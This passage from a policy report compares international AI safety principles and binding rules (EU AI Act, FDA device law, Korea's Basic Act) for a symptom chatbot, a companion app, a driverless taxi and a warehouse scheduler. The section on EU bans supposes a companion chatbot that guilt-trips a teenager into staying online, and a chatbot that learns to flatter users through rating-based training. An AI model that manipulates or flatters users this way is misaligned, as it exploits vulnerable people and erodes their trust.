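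UNESCO follows up on its recommendation by helping governments assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI. K4DD notes that UNESCO does this in cooperation with the state concerned, as it did in Mexico. K4DD also ranks the recommendation among the most "theoretically effective" texts because so many states have adopted it. But neither adoption nor a readiness assessment would show whether a particular chatbot gives dangerous advice.

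WHO, the UN's health agency, has written the most detailed advice that applies to the symptom chatbot. Its 2021 guidance on AI for health has six principles. The one on safety is that a system should meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy before anyone deploys it, and that developers and users should keep measuring its performance afterwards. People should also remain in control of medical decisions, and patients harmed by an algorithm's decision should have a way to question it and obtain redress.

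In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind today's chatbots. It lists patients investigating their own symptoms as one of five main uses in health. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models intended for health care, and that they require independent audits after release when a company deploys a model on a large scale. The auditors should publish results broken down by user characteristics, such as age or disability.

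Here WHO comes closer than the others to naming who should do the checking. The weak point is the word "intended", because a general chatbot that answers millions of medical questions may escape approval if its developer never describes it as a medical product. Medical device regulators have their own principles for machine learning, but these too usually apply only once a product counts as a device.

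### The G7, Britain, China and Japan

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote its Hiroshima code of conduct for companies instead of governments. Published in October 2023, it lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should test a system before and after release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should watch for incidents and misuse, make it easy for users to report faults, and share information about incidents with governments and other companies. For every significant new release, they should publish a report on the system's capabilities, limits and unsuitable uses.

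Since 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. Companies that take part answer a long questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Outsiders can compare what companies claim to do, but the OECD does not audit the answers. Developers made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

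In a 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. In 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans for doing so. The medicines regulator, for example, would work out what "safety" means for a diagnostic tool, and the workplace regulator would do the same for a scheduling algorithm. Regulators can use only the powers they already have, so a product that falls between two regulators' remits may get no attention from either. Parliament has gone further for self-driving vehicles, with a 2024 statute that requires the government to issue safety principles.

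A Chinese national committee on cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework catalogues risks, separating those that arise from the technology, such as unreliable output, from those that arise from its use, and matches them with technical and organisational measures. Under the framework, service providers should publicise their products' capabilities, limits and suitable uses. Organisations that use AI in critical fields should be able to switch quickly to human or conventional methods after an accident. The 2025 version also covers people becoming dependent on human-like chatbots, which none of the 2019 to 2023 texts treats as a separate risk.

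The framework is not binding, although China has separate binding rules on generative AI. The people who draft technical standards also wrote the framework, so companies have good reason to read it as a preview of later requirements.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, mostly sets out duties for the government and places few on companies. It created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and requires a national plan and guidelines in line with international norms. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for those that refuse.

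If an AI system violates people's rights, the Japanese government can investigate and offer guidance or advice. A developer that ignored the advice would risk its reputation and its relations with officials, which can matter a great deal in Japan. Other Japanese law still applies, so a chatbot that qualified as a medical device would need approval. The Act shows that a statute can bind companies only slightly more than a principle does, and that whether a country has an AI law is a poor guide to how much its companies have to do.

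### The texts side by side

| Text | Safety | Proportionality | Human oversight | Transparency | Accountability | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No unreasonable risk, including in foreseeable misuse | Safeguards suited to the context | People can override, repair or retire a system | Disclose capabilities, limits and the use of AI | Each organisation according to its role; traceable records | Information for challenging an output |
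| UNESCO | Avoid and address unwanted harm | Use no more AI than a legitimate aim needs | People keep final responsibility | Explanations suited to the context | Impact assessments and audits | States should see that harms are investigated and redressed |
| WHO | Meet safety and efficacy requirements before use; keep monitoring | No separate principle | People control medical decisions | Publish information before deployment | Clear responsibility for developers and users | Ways to question decisions and obtain redress |
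| Hiroshima code | Internal and independent testing | Measures match the risk | No separate action | A public report for each significant release | Published risk management policies | Channels for reporting faults only |
| UK principles | Manage risks throughout a system's life | Regulators adapt to the context | Part of governance | "Appropriate" transparency | Clear lines of responsibility | People can contest harmful outcomes where appropriate |
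| China's framework | Match each kind of risk with safeguards | Stricter control of higher risks | Switch to human or conventional methods after an accident | Publicise capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Separate guidance for developers, providers and users | Public complaints channel |

The texts are most alike on safety and transparency. They cover redress least, and the gap is widest in the Hiroshima code, the text addressed most directly to the companies behind large models. Under the code, someone injured by a chatbot's advice could report the fault to its developer but would have to look elsewhere for compensation.

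### What the principles mean for a symptom chatbot

A developer that took all of these texts seriously would know roughly what to do. It would test the chatbot on realistic cases before and after release, and have outsiders do some of the testing. It would publish the chatbot's weaknesses, such as difficulty recognising an asthma attack in somebody who can still speak in full sentences. It would also make it easy for a worried user to reach a nurse, a doctor or an emergency line.

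These principles do constrain developers. A developer could not plausibly claim to follow any of the texts if it released a health chatbot without testing it, hid a known fault, or gave users no way to reach a person.

None of them tells the developer when the chatbot is good enough. Suppose 10,000 people consult it each day, of whom 100 have an emergency and 9,900 have minor complaints. The current version misses 5% of the emergencies and sends 20% of the people with minor complaints to hospital. A more cautious version would miss 2% but send 40%. The developer would then have:

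- Current version: 5 missed emergencies and 1,980 needless hospital trips a day.
- Cautious version: 2 missed emergencies and 3,960 needless trips a day.

The cautious version catches three more emergencies but causes 1,980 more needless trips, or 660 for each extra emergency caught. A health service with empty waiting rooms might accept that, but in one with ten-hour queues, the extra patients might delay care for people who are seriously ill. Both versions could satisfy every safety principle in the table, and so could a much worse one if its developer called its error rate reasonable.

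The texts also don't specify what counts as proof. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that under-triage rates depend heavily on the format of the test, so a developer could choose the format with the lowest rate and truthfully report that it had tested its product. It could also test too few cases. If a chatbot misses none of 30 independent emergency cases, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. The Hiroshima code calls for independent testers, but the developer can choose and pay them, and no agency has to accept their findings.

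General advice to test AI systems can also miss differences between languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that countries test systems in their own languages. A developer that tested its chatbot only in English would have followed the general advice but still know little about the risk to someone describing chest pain in Yoruba.

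Finally, the principles don't specify what happens if the chatbot fails. The approval agency WHO asks for could refuse or withdraw permission, but only in a country that has set one up. Elsewhere, the developer decides whether to fix the fault, add a warning or leave the product on sale.

### A treaty that binds states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. It requires states to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its articles cover transparency and oversight, reliability, accountability, remedies and risk management.

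States can meet these obligations through legislation, administrative measures or other means. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention applies existing human rights duties to AI and does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. States have even more freedom with private companies, since they can either apply the convention's principles to them directly or address the risks through other suitable measures.

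The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records how three signatories have chosen to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will rely on its existing AI Act. A developer that already complies with the AI Act would therefore probably notice little change when the treaty takes effect. Someone injured by a chatbot in Norway or Ukraine would still bring a claim under national law.

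The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the European law journal eucrim. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch database showed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU does not belong to the Council of Europe, so at least three of the Council's members still have to ratify. A signature shows political support and obliges a state not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but does not yet oblige it to carry the treaty out.

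### The calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and focuses on cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and loss of human control. Some of its promises would also help with bad medical advice, although that is not one of its priorities.

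The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. It also commits them to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". With these qualifications, a company could sign without changing its practices. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down. This commitment is firmer because an outsider given access could check whether the mechanisms exist.

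Governments recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages". That description would not cover one patient who delays going to hospital, or even a thousand such patients if nobody connected their cases. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers with concerns about systemic risks, which could reveal hidden safety problems.

The list of signatories has kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. A day later the Dutch government listed nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, no longer including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. By 23 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's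 Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch. The text contains no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

At the Paris Peace Forum that week, dozens of countries also signed a separate declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Speakers there argued that children should never be exposed to untested models, which applies more directly to companion chatbots than anything in the Paris Call.

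Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request, calling on UN member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that Guterres wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

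The next day Guterres told the UN Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. The comparison supports something stronger than a set of principles, because makers must get an aircraft certified or a drug approved before they can sell it. It is not yet clear from Guterres's proposal whether AI developers would need anything similar.

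A one-year deadline looks very ambitious, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and the governments that would have to agree are moving in different directions. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

### Are principles too vague to breach?

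Principles can be adopted faster than treaties, which is usually the first argument made for them. The OECD agreed to form an expert group in May 2018 and adopted its principles in May 2019, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty had one ratification after being open for signature for two years. But adopting principles quickly does not necessarily protect people quickly. Almost seven years after the OECD adopted its principles, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with an unreliable crisis banner.

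Principles also let governments with very different political systems agree. A month after the OECD adopted its text, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and the United States, welcomed principles drawn from it. The text also gave later lawmakers common wording to borrow, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the OECD's words. A developer that sells in many countries benefits when "AI system" means the same thing in each. But governments may agree easily because the words commit them to little. They can all endorse "safety" even if one means preventing misdiagnoses and another means preventing political unrest.

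The third advantage is that principles can adapt. The OECD updated its definition of AI in 2023 and its principles in 2024, partly to cover generative AI. Some of the wording also stays current without updates, because it refers to measures "consistent with the state of the art". As researchers find better ways to test chatbots, a developer following the principles should adopt them without waiting for a new text. But if no developer tests long conversations, any one of them can argue that the state of the art does not include such tests.

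The main objection to the OECD's safety principle is that it is too vague for anyone to breach. Suppose a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest, and the family accuses the developer of ignoring the principle. The developer can answer that some errors are unavoidable, that it tested the chatbot, and that the overall risk was reasonable given how many people the chatbot helps. Nothing in the principle shows that this answer is wrong.

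Courts can give a vague word a usable meaning by applying it to particular cases. British employers must do what is "reasonably practicable", and judges have spent decades deciding what that requires. When a court rules on an accident, it can punish the employer and set a precedent for the next case. Nobody rules on whether a chatbot meets the OECD's principles, so the word "unreasonable" in them is as vague as it was in 2019.

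The objection is also weaker for provisions that a company either meets or doesn't, such as publishing a report for its latest model, which the Hiroshima code calls for, or letting users report faults. Journalists and researchers can check these without a court, and a company that signed up and then published nothing would clearly have broken its word. The provisions that are too vague to breach are mostly about results, such as how often the chatbot may be wrong, and these provisions matter most to the patient.

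Macron has proposed attaching consequences to the Paris Call's principles by making agreement to them a condition of access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in November that a country should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as a condition of sale, and that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in that country. Under either proposal, a breach would cost the developer money, but a government would still need to name someone to decide when a breach had occurred and give them access to the evidence.

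## Working out which binding rules apply to a system

Most binding rules cover only some AI systems, unlike a principle such as "be safe", which covers all of them. A medical device, a companion app and a tool for managing staff fall under different laws, with different regulators and starting dates. A developer therefore has to classify its system before it can list its duties. If it misclassifies the system, it may pay for certification it never needed or sell a product unlawfully.

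The EU's AI Act has the most detailed classification scheme. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there. Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Does a ban apply?
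2. Is the system a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one?
3. Is its use on the Act's list of high-risk uses?
4. If so, does an exemption apply?
5. Which general laws apply in any case?

A developer that answers yes to the first question has to stop. If the answer to the second or third is yes, the duties for high-risk systems usually apply, including risk management, testing and human oversight. The last question matters for everyone, because high-risk systems must also comply with general law.

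The most detailed help with these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the law. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

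### Bans that turn on harm

Article 5 of the Act contains the bans, most of which have applied since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the current wording. Two of the bans apply only if a system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

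Suppose a companion app tells a 14-year-old that it will be lonely without her whenever she tries to log off, and she stays up until three most nights. The app plausibly exploits her age and changes her behaviour. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so it can apply even if the developer meant no harm. Significant harm is harder to establish, because a regulator would have to show that months of lost sleep had damaged the girl's health or were reasonably likely to, and there is little good evidence on how companion chatbots affect teenagers.

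A lonely adult has less protection because loneliness and grief are not on the list of vulnerabilities, though a lawyer might argue that some cases amount to a disability or a specific social situation. Otherwise the regulator would need to prove purposeful manipulation or deception, which would be difficult if the chatbot had learned to flatter people through training on users' ratings.

The newest ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" systems, which generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council justify it partly by the lasting psychological harm to victims, but a regulator does not have to prove harm in each case. A developer breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate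 such material without significant technical changes to the system and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A person or company using a system breaks the ban only by making such material with it. Systems already on the market get no exemption, as the law firm Cooley notes.

A developer cannot avoid this ban by declaring another purpose for its product, although the declared purpose matters a great deal in most of the Act, as it does in medical device law.

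### Regulated products and their safety components

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk class, one through product law and one through the list of uses. The product route starts from a list of EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, which covers medical devices, toys, lifts, cars and much else. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions:

- It is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product.
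- The law in question requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition in July 2026 because they thought the original was too unclear and risked covering harmless systems. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component. Under a further paragraph, however, any such system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

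The European Commission gives examples of how to tell whether an AI system is a safety component. A system that makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only learns when a family likes its heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill. Lane assistance in a car may be intended for comfort, but it is a safety component because suddenly steering the wrong way could cause a collision.

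So the narrowing is probably smaller than it sounds. It mostly excludes products that were unlikely to hurt anyone, along with products that need an outside assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference.

The European Commission counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks. A chatbot inside a teddy bear might therefore be a safety component of the toy if it could seriously disturb a child, and the bear would be a high-risk product if toy law required an outside assessment. The same chatbot sold as an app is not part of any toy, so the product route would not cover it.

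Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product, instead of using an outside assessor, if it follows official standards. A product checked this way stays in the high-risk class.

The duties that come with the high-risk class depend on which section of Annex I lists the product law. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in Section B products, which include cars, trains and aircraft. The EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules. A driverless taxi can therefore be classed as high-risk even though nearly all of its developer's duties come from vehicle law.

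The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Manufacturers of products such as warehouse robots had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. They will now follow the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council require a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so people working near the robots should be no less protected, but this depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, but the July amendment left them in Section A.

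### The list of high-risk uses

The other route is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, such as policing, migration, education and employment. Most entries are there to protect people's rights. Only a few directly concern safety and health, mainly those on critical infrastructure, the management of workers and emergency services.

The list is exhaustive. It doesn't include medical advice or companionship, however dangerous either turns out to be. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas. Companionship doesn't seem to fit any of them, so adding companion chatbots would probably require new legislation.

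The entry on employment covers AI systems that make decisions affecting the terms of people's work, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A warehouse scheduler that gives the hardest shifts to the fastest packers clearly falls under it. One that fills shifts from a list of available staff, without looking at how anyone works, may not, unless its decisions affect the terms of employment. The simpler scheduler could exhaust people just as badly, but coverage depends on how the system treats individuals, regardless of how many late finishes they get.

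DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the classification of an AI system used in employment depends on whether it materially influences decisions, even if a human is formally responsible for them. A manager's signature on the rota therefore does not change the system's classification.

The entry on emergencies covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending help or triage emergency patients. The European Commission says this includes chatbots that assess how urgently people contacting a mental health crisis service need help. A companion app is outside the list, even if a teenager confides in it during a similar crisis.

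One of the Commission's examples of a tool outside the list looks doubtful. The tool transcribes emergency calls when the line is poor or the caller is panicking, and the Commission excludes it because it does not evaluate or classify the call. But a transcription tool can invent text, as Whisper did, and the pauses and background noise that seemed to trigger Whisper's errors are common in emergency calls. A dispatcher could send the wrong help because of an invented sentence.

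### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class if it does not pose a significant risk, which in practice means that it meets one of four conditions. It must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
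- prepare for an assessment without making one.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that shows rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties may qualify because it only presents facts, but a tool that ranks the casualties would not. A developer also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because regulators would assess the parts together if they jointly influence a decision.

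No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their behaviour, health or work performance. The scheduler that rates individual packers therefore does not qualify for an exemption.

The weak point of the exemption is that the developer decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, and a regulator can ask to see the assessment. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in the 2026 amendment, but according to Cooley, Parliament and the member states kept it and simplified the procedure. Keeping it was sensible, because without the database a regulator might learn about a wrongly exempted system only after it had hurt somebody.

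These exemptions do not apply to the product route. An AI system in a medical device that needs an outside assessment stays in the high-risk class even if its task is only preparatory.

### General laws that catch the rest

Systems that are neither banned nor high-risk must still comply with general law. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. EU workplace law requires employers to protect staff from every work-related risk, and this applies to the warehouse whichever kind of scheduler it uses.

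The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is the main fallback for consumer products. The AI Act expressly leaves product-safety law in place, and its preamble describes this regulation as a "safety net" for AI products outside the high-risk class. Companies may sell consumers only products that present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risk, under normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Manufacturers must analyse the risks before sale, and authorities can order a dangerous product off the market.

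Several parts of the regulation suit companion chatbots well. A manufacturer must consider vulnerable users such as children, how long people use the product, and any functions that learn or change over time. It must also consider foreseeable use, so a warning in the terms of service against asking medical questions would not excuse it from considering the risks of such questions.

It is less clear whether the regulation covers apps. It defines a product as an "item" and, unlike the EU's new liability directive, does not expressly mention software. A chatbot inside a toy or a speaker is clearly part of an item, but a developer could argue that one on a website is only a service. The regulation also does not cover vehicles that a transport company operates for its passengers, or tools that only employers use. Among the four example systems, it could therefore apply only to the two chatbots,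 and both developers could dispute that it does.

### Missing standards and later dates

The EU originally planned to apply most high-risk duties from August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Most bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that a chatbot is AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
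| Ban on nudification and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for systems on the list of high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume it has met the legal requirements that the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards under the AI Act by April 2025, but the work ran late.

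Companies can comply without technical standards, but it is much harder. Under the Act, for example, a developer must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A technical standard can explain how to choose them. Otherwise, each developer has to devise its own method without knowing whether the regulator will accept it. In Kaplow's terms, the legislators left a vague legal standard in the statute and expected the technical bodies to supply precise rules, which arrived late.

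Other parts of the system were late too. The European Parliament and Council also blame delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due on 2 February 2026 and appeared in draft three and a half months later. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says this delay helped speed the amendment through and reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

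A delay makes sense if the alternative is to punish companies for failing to meet requirements that nobody has explained. But it leaves people exposed to the systems without the protection of those requirements in the meantime, and it rewards slow work on standards. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in late 2027.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarify that one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a scheduling tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. The exemption may matter less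 for chatbots, since developers replace their models often, but it gives the maker of an old workplace tool a reason not to improve it.

### The American line between medical and wellness products

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so a developer there mostly has to work out which existing agency has authority over its product. For health software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority if the software is a medical device.

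A device, under federal law, is a product intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition. Two of them matter here: software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease, and some software that supports clinical decisions. Decision-support software escapes device law only if it meets all of four conditions:

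- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new guidance that loosened its approach to both decision-support and wellness software. It had previously expected decision-support software to offer the professional several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also accepts that a wearable can estimate measurements such as blood pressure without being regulated as a device,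 provided the maker sells it for wellness and not for diagnosing or managing a disease. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent the wearables company Whoop a warning letter about a blood-pressure feature.

Suppose a program recommends one antibiotic for a urinary infection and shows the guideline behind its choice. The program may now stay outside device law if a company sells it to doctors. If the company sells it to patients, the decision-support exclusion does not apply, because patients are not health care professionals. The distinction makes sense because a doctor can spot a bad recommendation that a patient might follow.

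Developers of general chatbots argue instead that their products don't need the exclusion because they aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Oddly, this means that software for doctors has to meet four conditions to stay outside device law, while a chatbot that advises patients directly may stay outside because of how its developer describes it.

### South Korea's "high-impact" category

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A system falls into the Act's strictest category, "high-impact" AI, if it can significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and operates in one of the areas the Act lists. These include health care, medical devices, transport, energy, drinking water, and decisions such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add areas by decree, which is easier than adding them would be in the EU.

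Developers must check in advance whether their systems fall into the high-impact category, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. This helps small companies, which in the EU would have to work it out themselves or pay a lawyer. Companies with high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible and keep people in charge. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

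A driverless taxi and an AI medical device both fit the Korean category easily. Whether the symptom chatbot fits is arguable, because a general chatbot is not obviously part of the health care system even when it advises patients. Neither the Korean list nor the European one includes companionship.

### The four systems classified

| System | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that people ask about symptoms | Not a medical device unless its developer intends a medical purpose; possibly high-risk as emergency triage; must disclose that it is AI | Not a medical device unless the intended use is medical; general consumer and liability law |
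| Companion chatbot used by teenagers | Not high-risk; banned if it exploits their age and causes or is likely to cause significant harm; product-safety law may apply | Not a medical device unless sold as treatment; some states have companion chatbot laws |
| Driverless taxi | High-risk through its safety components, but vehicle law supplies nearly all the duties | Maker certifies that it meets federal vehicle standards; states decide whether and where it may operate |
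| Warehouse scheduling algorithm | High-risk if it allocates work by individual behaviour or traits, or evaluates workers; workplace safety law applies anyway | No special federal class for AI; employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards |

The applicable rules are clearest for the driverless taxi, because governments were regulating vehicles long before AI. They are least certain for the two chatbots, since nobody has to prove that either is safe before release unless it counts as a medical device or a high-risk system.

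The American duty on employers is also narrower than the European one. It covers hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so a worker whose schedule causes depression would find it harder to use than one whose schedule makes them fall asleep while driving a forklift.

### How a general chatbot escapes device law

In both EU and US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. In the EU, this is the use that the manufacturer describes in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical documents. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over BioSemi's equipment for recording electrical activity in the brain, which Brain Products argued needed certification as a medical device. The court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

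OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" fits this framework closely because it uses the words that define a device in American law. The statement doesn't settle whether the product is a device, because the FDA can also infer intent from the product's design, its advertising and how the company distributes it. But the FDA has to make that case, and the product stays on sale until it does.

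There are good reasons to base the choice of rules on the developer's purpose. A company can then know its legal duties before it sells anything, which it could not if they depended on what customers later did. People also look up symptoms in search engines and library books, and few would want regulators to certify those. It is hard to see how a developer could prove that a general chatbot works for every illness, in every language, each time it updates the model. If the law required such proof, developers might block medical questions. That would hurt people who have no doctor to ask, and some who would otherwise have learned that their symptoms were urgent.

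On the other side, the danger to a patient is the same whatever the developer intended, and a disclaimer doesn't stop people from asking about chest pain. The rule also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that builds a symptom checker, tests it on patients and advertises the results has declared a medical purpose, so it must pay for certification. A competitor with a less reliable general chatbot can answer the same questions under a disclaimer without paying for certification. Over time, this could discourage developers from gathering the evidence that patients most need.

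The comparison with a library book also has limits, because an AI system can ask a user how long the pain has lasted and then advise that user to wait until Monday.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it. By this reasoning, a chatbot that its developer promotes for urgent health questions could count as an emergency triage system, which would make it high-risk even if it is not a medical device.

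That outcome is far from certain. The Commission's examples of emergency triage involve hospitals and emergency services, and may not cover a person asking a chatbot at home. The draft also cannot change the definition of a medical device, which is in a separate law. Developers might respond by repeating the exclusion in every document, which would satisfy the Commission without making any answer safer. They would still have to stop advertising the excluded use, and would lose some commercial benefit by doing so.

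A disclaimer can also shift duties to someone else. Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses a general chatbot to triage emergency patients may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would normally have to give the hospital documents, information about known faults and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then be responsible for a model that it cannot inspect or retrain.

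Regulators have options between certifying every chatbot and accepting every disclaimer. A product that has "Health" in its name and invites people to discuss their symptoms is much harder to defend as a general tool than a chatbot that also writes poems and fixes spreadsheets. Regulators could treat only the health product as a medical device, though developers might then move the health features back into the general chatbot.

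Another approach would be to follow the nudification ban, which depends on whether a harmful output is foreseeable and repeatable, and whether the developer has taken reasonable measures against it. A similar rule for health could require any developer whose chatbot foreseeably gives medical advice to test it on common emergencies and fix any failures found. This would demand far less than full certification, and a developer could not avoid it by describing its product differently. It would be harder to enforce than the nudification ban, because intimate images are usually easy to recognise, but doctors disagree about whether some asthma attacks are emergencies.

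## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A developer that knows which laws apply to its system usually still doesn't know how safe the system has to be, because few of these laws set a numerical limit on risk. Most require the developer to estimate the risk, reduce it and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From a list of hazards to a verdict

The most widely used method comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, last revised in 2019. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in the EU and the United States accept it as a way to meet parts of device law, so most device makers follow it. The company works through these steps:

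1. Describe what the product is for and how people will predictably misuse it.
2. List the hazards, and the chain of events through which each could hurt someone.
3. Estimate how probable and how severe each harm is.
4. Compare each risk with criteria set beforehand.
5. Reduce the risks that fail, first through safer design, then through protective measures, and last through warnings and training.
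6. Check that these measures work and have not created new risks.
7. Judge the residual risk, for each hazard and for the product as a whole.
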